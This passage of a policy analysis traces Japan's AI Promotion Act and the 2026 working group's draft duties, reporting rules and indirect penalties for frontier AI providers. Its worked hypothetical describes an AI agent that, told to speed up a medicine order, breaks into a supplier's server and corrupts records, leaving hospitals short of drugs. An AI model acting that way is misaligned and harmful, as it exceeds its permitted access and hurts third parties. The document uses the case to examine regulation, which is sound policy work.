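A member of the AI Strategy Council made the most developed case for the Act on 2 June 2025, five days after it passed. The member conceded that enforcement was weak but wanted the government to use this as a strength. The member argued that authorities with heavy penalties often hesitate to use them when a new technology raises unclear legal questions, and that without penalties, officials and companies could raise and investigate problems without fear. The member had in mind grey areas, issues that cut across several laws, and disputes so far left to the civil courts.

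This is a good argument when both sides want to find out what went wrong, since a company may well speak more openly if its answers cannot lead to a fine. It does not help when a company has decided to say nothing. The same member also said that amending the personal information law took enormous effort, and worried that the issues under debate might be out of date by the time a new law took effect. That is a reason for flexible rules, but also a reason not to wait for a grave risk before seeking stronger powers.

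Other supporters stressed continuity. The American think tank CSIS, in *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, presented the Act as part of a consistent and stable policy built on existing law. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* described a mix of soft and hard law that outsiders sometimes mistake for a "hands-off" policy. Ishiba told the June meeting that when AI harmed people's rights or interests, the state would need to investigate and, where necessary, guide the companies involved. The Act gave such investigations and guidance a statutory basis, which the 2024 guidelines had not.

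Lawyers disagreed about how to classify the Act. Inoue and Kamata call it soft law because it creates no enforceable rights or duties, though they suggest that ministries might later issue binding rules under delegated powers. Those powers would have to come from other statutes, since this Act delegates only matters concerning the headquarters. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, classes it as a "fundamental law", one that sets principles and national policy rather than detailed rules for private actors, but also sees it as a basis for binding regulation. One Asia Lawyers call it a bridgehead for stricter rules and warn companies that the lack of penalties does not mean there is no legal risk. Much of that risk lay in further legislation the Diet might pass.

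Critics object to what the Act leaves out. It recognises that AI can facilitate crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, but gives people harmed in these ways no new right to complain, demand an explanation or claim compensation. Their protection depends on older laws and on companies' willingness to accept advice. Older laws may offer little protection against a frontier model with dangerous abilities, so protection in that case depends largely on the developer.

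Wang Shuo of Tsinghua University and Yokoyama Hiromi of the University of Tokyo examined the strategy in a 2026 review for the journal *Risk Sciences*. Its publisher, KeAi, summarises their findings in *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* (2026). They argue that the main problem for Japan, an ageing country short of workers, was what it would lose by leaving AI unused. In their surveys across several countries, Japanese respondents were among the best at objective tests of AI knowledge but the least confident in their own understanding. They suggest that voluntary rules could constrain Japanese companies because these companies care about compliance and reputation, ministries are used to steering them through administrative guidance, and organised business works closely with government.

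The results were mixed even against the Act's own aim of promoting AI. After it passed, personal use of generative AI rose sharply and trials within companies approached international levels, but AI products were also improving quickly, so the Act was not necessarily responsible. The gap in deployment between large and small firms did not narrow. Wang and Yokoyama explain that promotion makes it cheaper to try AI but does not give a small firm the money, technical staff or managerial authority to replace old systems and redesign its work.

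Critics warn that voluntary compliance offers weak protection against rare events with severe effects. A company's good record in ordinary cases reveals little about how it would behave in an extreme one, when cooperation might mean withdrawing its most valuable product. They also fear that writing promotion into statute could make regulation harder to introduce later. The yearly revision of the Basic Plan, which continued after a change of prime minister, lets the government adjust budgets and priorities without amending the Act. But a new plan cannot compel a developer to hand over its safety tests. The Diet would have to amend the Act to require that.

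## From voluntary cooperation to draft penalties, September 2025 to November 2026

The AI Promotion Act came fully into force on 1 September 2025, and for the next year the government relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. By November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group had concluded that voluntary cooperation was not enough for the most capable AI. The group proposed legal duties for companies that provide such systems, and penalties for those that defy the authorities.

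### Article 16 in practice

Article 16 lets officials investigate and advise companies but not compel them to answer. The working group wrote in its draft outline of 18 November 2026 that the government had carried out inquiries under the article and that some operators had not cooperated. Nihon Jiji Shimbun, which quotes the draft at length, notes that the draft does not identify the operators or the inquiries.

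The reported refusals are weak evidence for a new law. It is unclear how many companies refused, or whether they develop frontier models, which the proposed rules would cover, or only less capable tools. A government asking for stronger powers also has an interest in reporting refusals. Still, a refused inquiry is a concrete case of voluntary effort failing, which was the 2025 interim report's test for legislation.

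The working group's members gave a mixed account at their first meeting on 28 October. The minutes, which Nihon Jiji Shimbun summarises, do not attribute remarks to individuals. One view was that voluntary information-gathering worked in some areas but not in others, and that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law. Another was that Article 16 is written for cases where someone's rights have already been infringed, so it was unclear whether officials could demand a report when harm was only threatened. A third was that the laws for particular industries apply close to the point of use, so nothing governs the development and testing of models.

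### Why the government reopened the law

For much of 2026, official policy still focused on getting more people to use AI. On 19 May, the Liberal Democratic Party's AI subcommittee published a white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), which proposed three changes of thinking. One was to move from "strong or weak regulation" to "the design of trust", a phrase that doesn't commit the party to either strong or weak regulation. The party's February 2024 proposal had been much firmer.

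The government's second AI Basic Plan followed on 14 July. In *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026), the Japan Association of New Economy objected that companies had less than a week to comment on the draft, and asked for about a month. It had made a similar complaint about the guideline issued under the Act in December 2025. Consultations this short leave little room for the wide participation that agile governance is supposed to involve.

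Cabinet Office slides from the same month, *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026), explain why promotion remained the priority. Outside Tokyo, the working-age population had fallen by about a fifth, or 15 million people, in 30 years. Real wages per person had risen by about 3% over a similar period, compared with about 50% in the United States. The slides cite an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could save 17.2% of working hours, equivalent to about 12 million workers. Officials promised to respond quickly as the technology advanced and to encourage ministries to review their own measures.

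Adoption of generative AI was still low in some of the industries that most needed workers. In October, it was 8.9% in health and social care and 12.4% in logistics and transport, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026). A law that discouraged hospitals from using AI would have worked against the government's main aim, which helps explain why the proposals that followed were so narrow.

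The working group gave security as its main reason for reopening the law. Its draft described growing concern since the start of 2026 about AI-assisted cyberattacks, about terrorism using chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and about serious harm from AI that behaves unexpectedly. The group also noted that the EU and California already placed duties on AI developers and providers, so Japan would no longer be acting ahead of others.

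On 22 October, a new council on AI and digital reform, chaired by Chief Cabinet Secretary Kihara Minoru, took up five issues, including a review of the AI Promotion Act and how to treat contracts made by AI agents. The working group first met six days later. On 9 November, Prime Minister Takaichi told an international conference on AI security hosted by the French government that Japan would review the Act and related rules.

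### What the working group would regulate

The working group has seven members and sits under the expert panel that advises the AI Strategy Headquarters. Shishido George, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs it. The other members are two professors, two lawyers, the chief executive of ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren. Unlike the 2024 study group, it has no consumer adviser. Shiozaki Akihisa, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, told the first meeting that a simple debate about stronger or weaker regulation was no longer adequate.

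At the second meeting, on 11 November, the secretariat presented a grid that separated AI systems above a certain level of capability from all others, and specified risks from other risks. The secretariat saw a strong need for hard law in only one of the four cells, highly capable AI with specified risks. Existing laws and guidelines would deal with the other three. The 18 November draft defined the specified risks as misuse of AI for cyberattacks or terrorism, and unexpected behaviour by AI, where these could seriously disrupt society.

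The amendment would leave most AI governed as it was in 2024. The new rules would not cover a biased recruitment tool, however capable its underlying model, because discrimination is not a specified risk. They also would not cover training a frontier model on pirated novels. The amendment would therefore do little for most of the people who commented in the 2024–25 consultation. However, some working group members had argued that not every problem should be handled through AI law, particularly where privacy and industry laws already applied.

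The secretariat also distinguished AI service providers from users. It argued that criminal law and industry laws already cover much of what users do, but that no existing statute adequately covers providers. The draft described it as reasonable for the upstream provider of a model to take the safety measures, and urged caution about imposing the same duties on companies that build that model into their own products. In the earlier example, the main burden would fall on the frontier developer A, and probably not on the insurer B. The working group also considered exempting services that are low-risk by design, such as those built for one narrow purpose.

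### The missing threshold

The working group has not decided how capable a system must be for the new duties to apply. Its papers compare two foreign thresholds based on the computing power used in training. The EU's is still 10^25 operations, while California and some other American states use 10^26, so the EU rule covers more models.

Computing power has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training begins. At the first meeting, however, the old objection that capable models need less and less of it was raised again, along with a suggestion to also measure what a model can do. Measuring capability would track the danger more closely, but a company might not know whether the law covered it until it had built and tested the model. That would make it harder to address another concern from the meeting, that companies will hold back if they can't tell whether a rule applies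 to them.

The draft acknowledged the problem and called for clear and predictable criteria. It proposed a second condition, how widely people in Japan use the service, which is easier to check. As of 18 November, neither condition had a numerical threshold.

### Duties, orders and indirect penalties

The first version of the proposals, on 11 November, had four elements: a duty to take safety measures, reports to the government, a power to recommend improvements, and a power to issue orders backed by penalties. A week later, members considered a draft outline by circulating papers instead of meeting. The working group had by then split the reporting element in two, so that companies would report serious harm when it occurred and officials could also demand information. The draft also gave AISI a larger role but did not specify how much it would grow.

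The working group rejected penalties for developing or using AI, or for neglecting safety measures in itself. It proposed only indirect penalties, which punish a company for defying an official demand or order. The draft was not entirely consistent about when these would apply. One passage applied them to breaches of reporting duties and orders, and another to ignoring a recommendation or a demand for a report. According to press accounts of the 27 November outline, a company that ignores a recommendation would first receive an order, which partly resolves the inconsistency.

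The Chinese technology site IT Home (2026), relaying a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo in *日本拟修改人工智能法*, gives examples of the safety measures. Companies would have to make their AI refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and prevent it from exceeding its limits, for instance by unexpectedly breaking into another company's servers.

*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the small technology site Paktechstan, lists several powers that the agency reports do not mention, including on-site inspections and the public naming of companies. These details are less certain than the rest.

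Suppose that company A is based abroad and offers an AI agent that many people in Japan use. A wholesaler asks the agent to speed up its orders of medicine. The agent breaks into a supplier's server to move the wholesaler up the queue, corrupts the delivery records, and leaves dozens of hospitals short of drugs. If the amendment were in force, the case might proceed as follows:

1. A should already have had measures to keep its agent out of other companies' systems. If these were poor, A has failed in its duty but does not yet face a penalty.
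2. A reports the incident. Officials demand more, such as the agent's activity logs and the results of A's safety tests. Refusing this demand could bring a penalty.
3. AISI helps to assess the agent and its safeguards. By Faisal's account, officials could also inspect A's premises.
4. The government recommends specific improvements. A can still refuse without being fined, although Faisal reports that the government could publish its name.
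5. If A does not act on the recommendation, the government orders it to do so.
6. If A disobeys the order, it faces a penalty.

The wholesaler is a user, so these penalties would not apply to it. A can refuse every request under the present Act without penalty, so the amendment would mainly change what happens when a company refuses. If A cooperated throughout, it would pay no fine under the amended Act, however much harm its agent had caused, and the hospitals would have to claim compensation under other laws.

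Recommendations and orders take time, so the process may be too slow to stop an agent that is still breaking into servers. Members had raised the possibility of emergency orders and of direct penalties where public safety was at stake. The draft ruled out direct penalties, and its list of contents included no separate emergency power.

The other weak point is that officials cannot demand an account of an incident they have never heard of. If penalties applied only to refused demands, A might do better to hide the break-in than to report it. A penalty for failing to report serious harm would close this gap, and the draft's reference to breaches of reporting duties suggests that the working group intended one, but the bill will need to make this explicit. According to Faisal, false reports would also bring penalties.

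### What the companies asked for

The working group heard from six companies on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Anthropic Japan, Google and OpenAI Japan. The Cabinet Office withheld the papers of Sakana AI and OpenAI Japan, so outsiders cannot compare the bill with what OpenAI, apparently one of its intended targets, requested.

Anthropic Japan went furthest in favour of binding rules. It called voluntary efforts by AI companies insufficient and supported clear rules and government oversight, limited to developers of the most advanced models. It suggested mandatory reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept the same model evaluation and report, and reports under the Hiroshima AI Process to count towards any legal duty. Common standards would save Anthropic money, because it already faces foreign rules,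 but would also spare a small Japanese team from repeating tests that others had done well. Microsoft had taken a similar position in 2024.

Google warned against a rigid approach and asked Japan not to impose duties that apply before a company releases an AI service. If the government required incident reports, Google wanted them to fit existing rules on reporting cyberattacks and to cover mainly cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. This would prevent many trivial reports, but it would also exclude near misses, such as an agent that A caught inside the supplier's server before it changed anything. Officials could learn from near misses with the least harm. The draft took a middle position. Companies would have to report serious harm that had occurred, but the working group also considered it essential that officials could gather information when such harm was likely.

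Google's objection to duties before release is harder to reconcile with the proposals. A model that explains how to make a biological weapon can cause harm as soon as it is released, so a duty to make it refuse such requests has little value unless the developer has done so beforehand. The draft's duty to take safety measures seems to require this, although the working group did not propose a licence or official approval before release.

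SB Intuitions, the SoftBank group's AI developer, wanted the government to request only the information it needed and to protect trade secrets. Like SoftBank in the earlier consultation, it feared that companies in Japan would bear the costs if foreign services escaped the rules. Members of the working group shared this concern.

The draft likewise called for the law to cover a foreign service used to a certain extent in Japan, but this does not settle what happens when a company with no office or assets there ignores an order. IT Home (2026), also relaying Kyodo, reported on 12 November in *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施，拟修订法律应对拒不配合的恶意企业* that officials still had to consider how to protect Japanese users if the law covered American model developers. A company that earns a lot of money in Japan has a reason to obey whatever the fine, and that reason is much weaker for a company with few paying customers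 there.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to regulate. At the first meeting, members raised the case of an open-weight model whose developer is unknown. The draft places its duties on companies that provide AI as a service, so it is unclear who would be responsible when criminals run a downloaded copy on their own computers. Google asked for safety standards that apply to every company, whether or not its models are open. Such standards would treat competitors equally, but an order to a developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

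### The outline of 27 November

On 27 November, the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill to add penalties to the AI law. Jiji Press (2026), in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, reported that providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures to prevent cyberattacks, and that the panel apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. A longer version of the report, carried by Tuoi Tre News (2026), says the bill also covers reports of serious incidents, recommendations, orders, and punishment for companies that disobey the orders. According to IT Home's account of the Kyodo report, the rules would apply to companies with a certain number of users in Japan whose AI could cause a serious accident. The government had not yet settled the detailed criteria.

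Faisal gives the maximum penalties as a fine of 100 million yen, about $628,000, for companies and a year in prison for individuals. Neither Jiji's report nor IT Home's account of Kyodo's gives a maximum, so these figures remain unconfirmed. If they are right, the fine would be small by international standards. The working group's comparison lists maximum fines of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million in the EU, and civil penalties of up to $1 million in California and similar states. The Japanese fine would be trivial for a leading developer, so the pressure to comply would have to come mostly from the order itself, the publicity and the risk to individual managers. A manager who never visits Japan, however, is unlikely to be imprisoned there.

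The government wants to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet. Faisal expects it to be submitted in the ordinary session of 2027, which usually opens in January. Meanwhile, the government plans to review more than 16,000 other laws and regulations to remove legal obstacles to the use of AI, Ziegler (2026) reported on 5 December in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz*.
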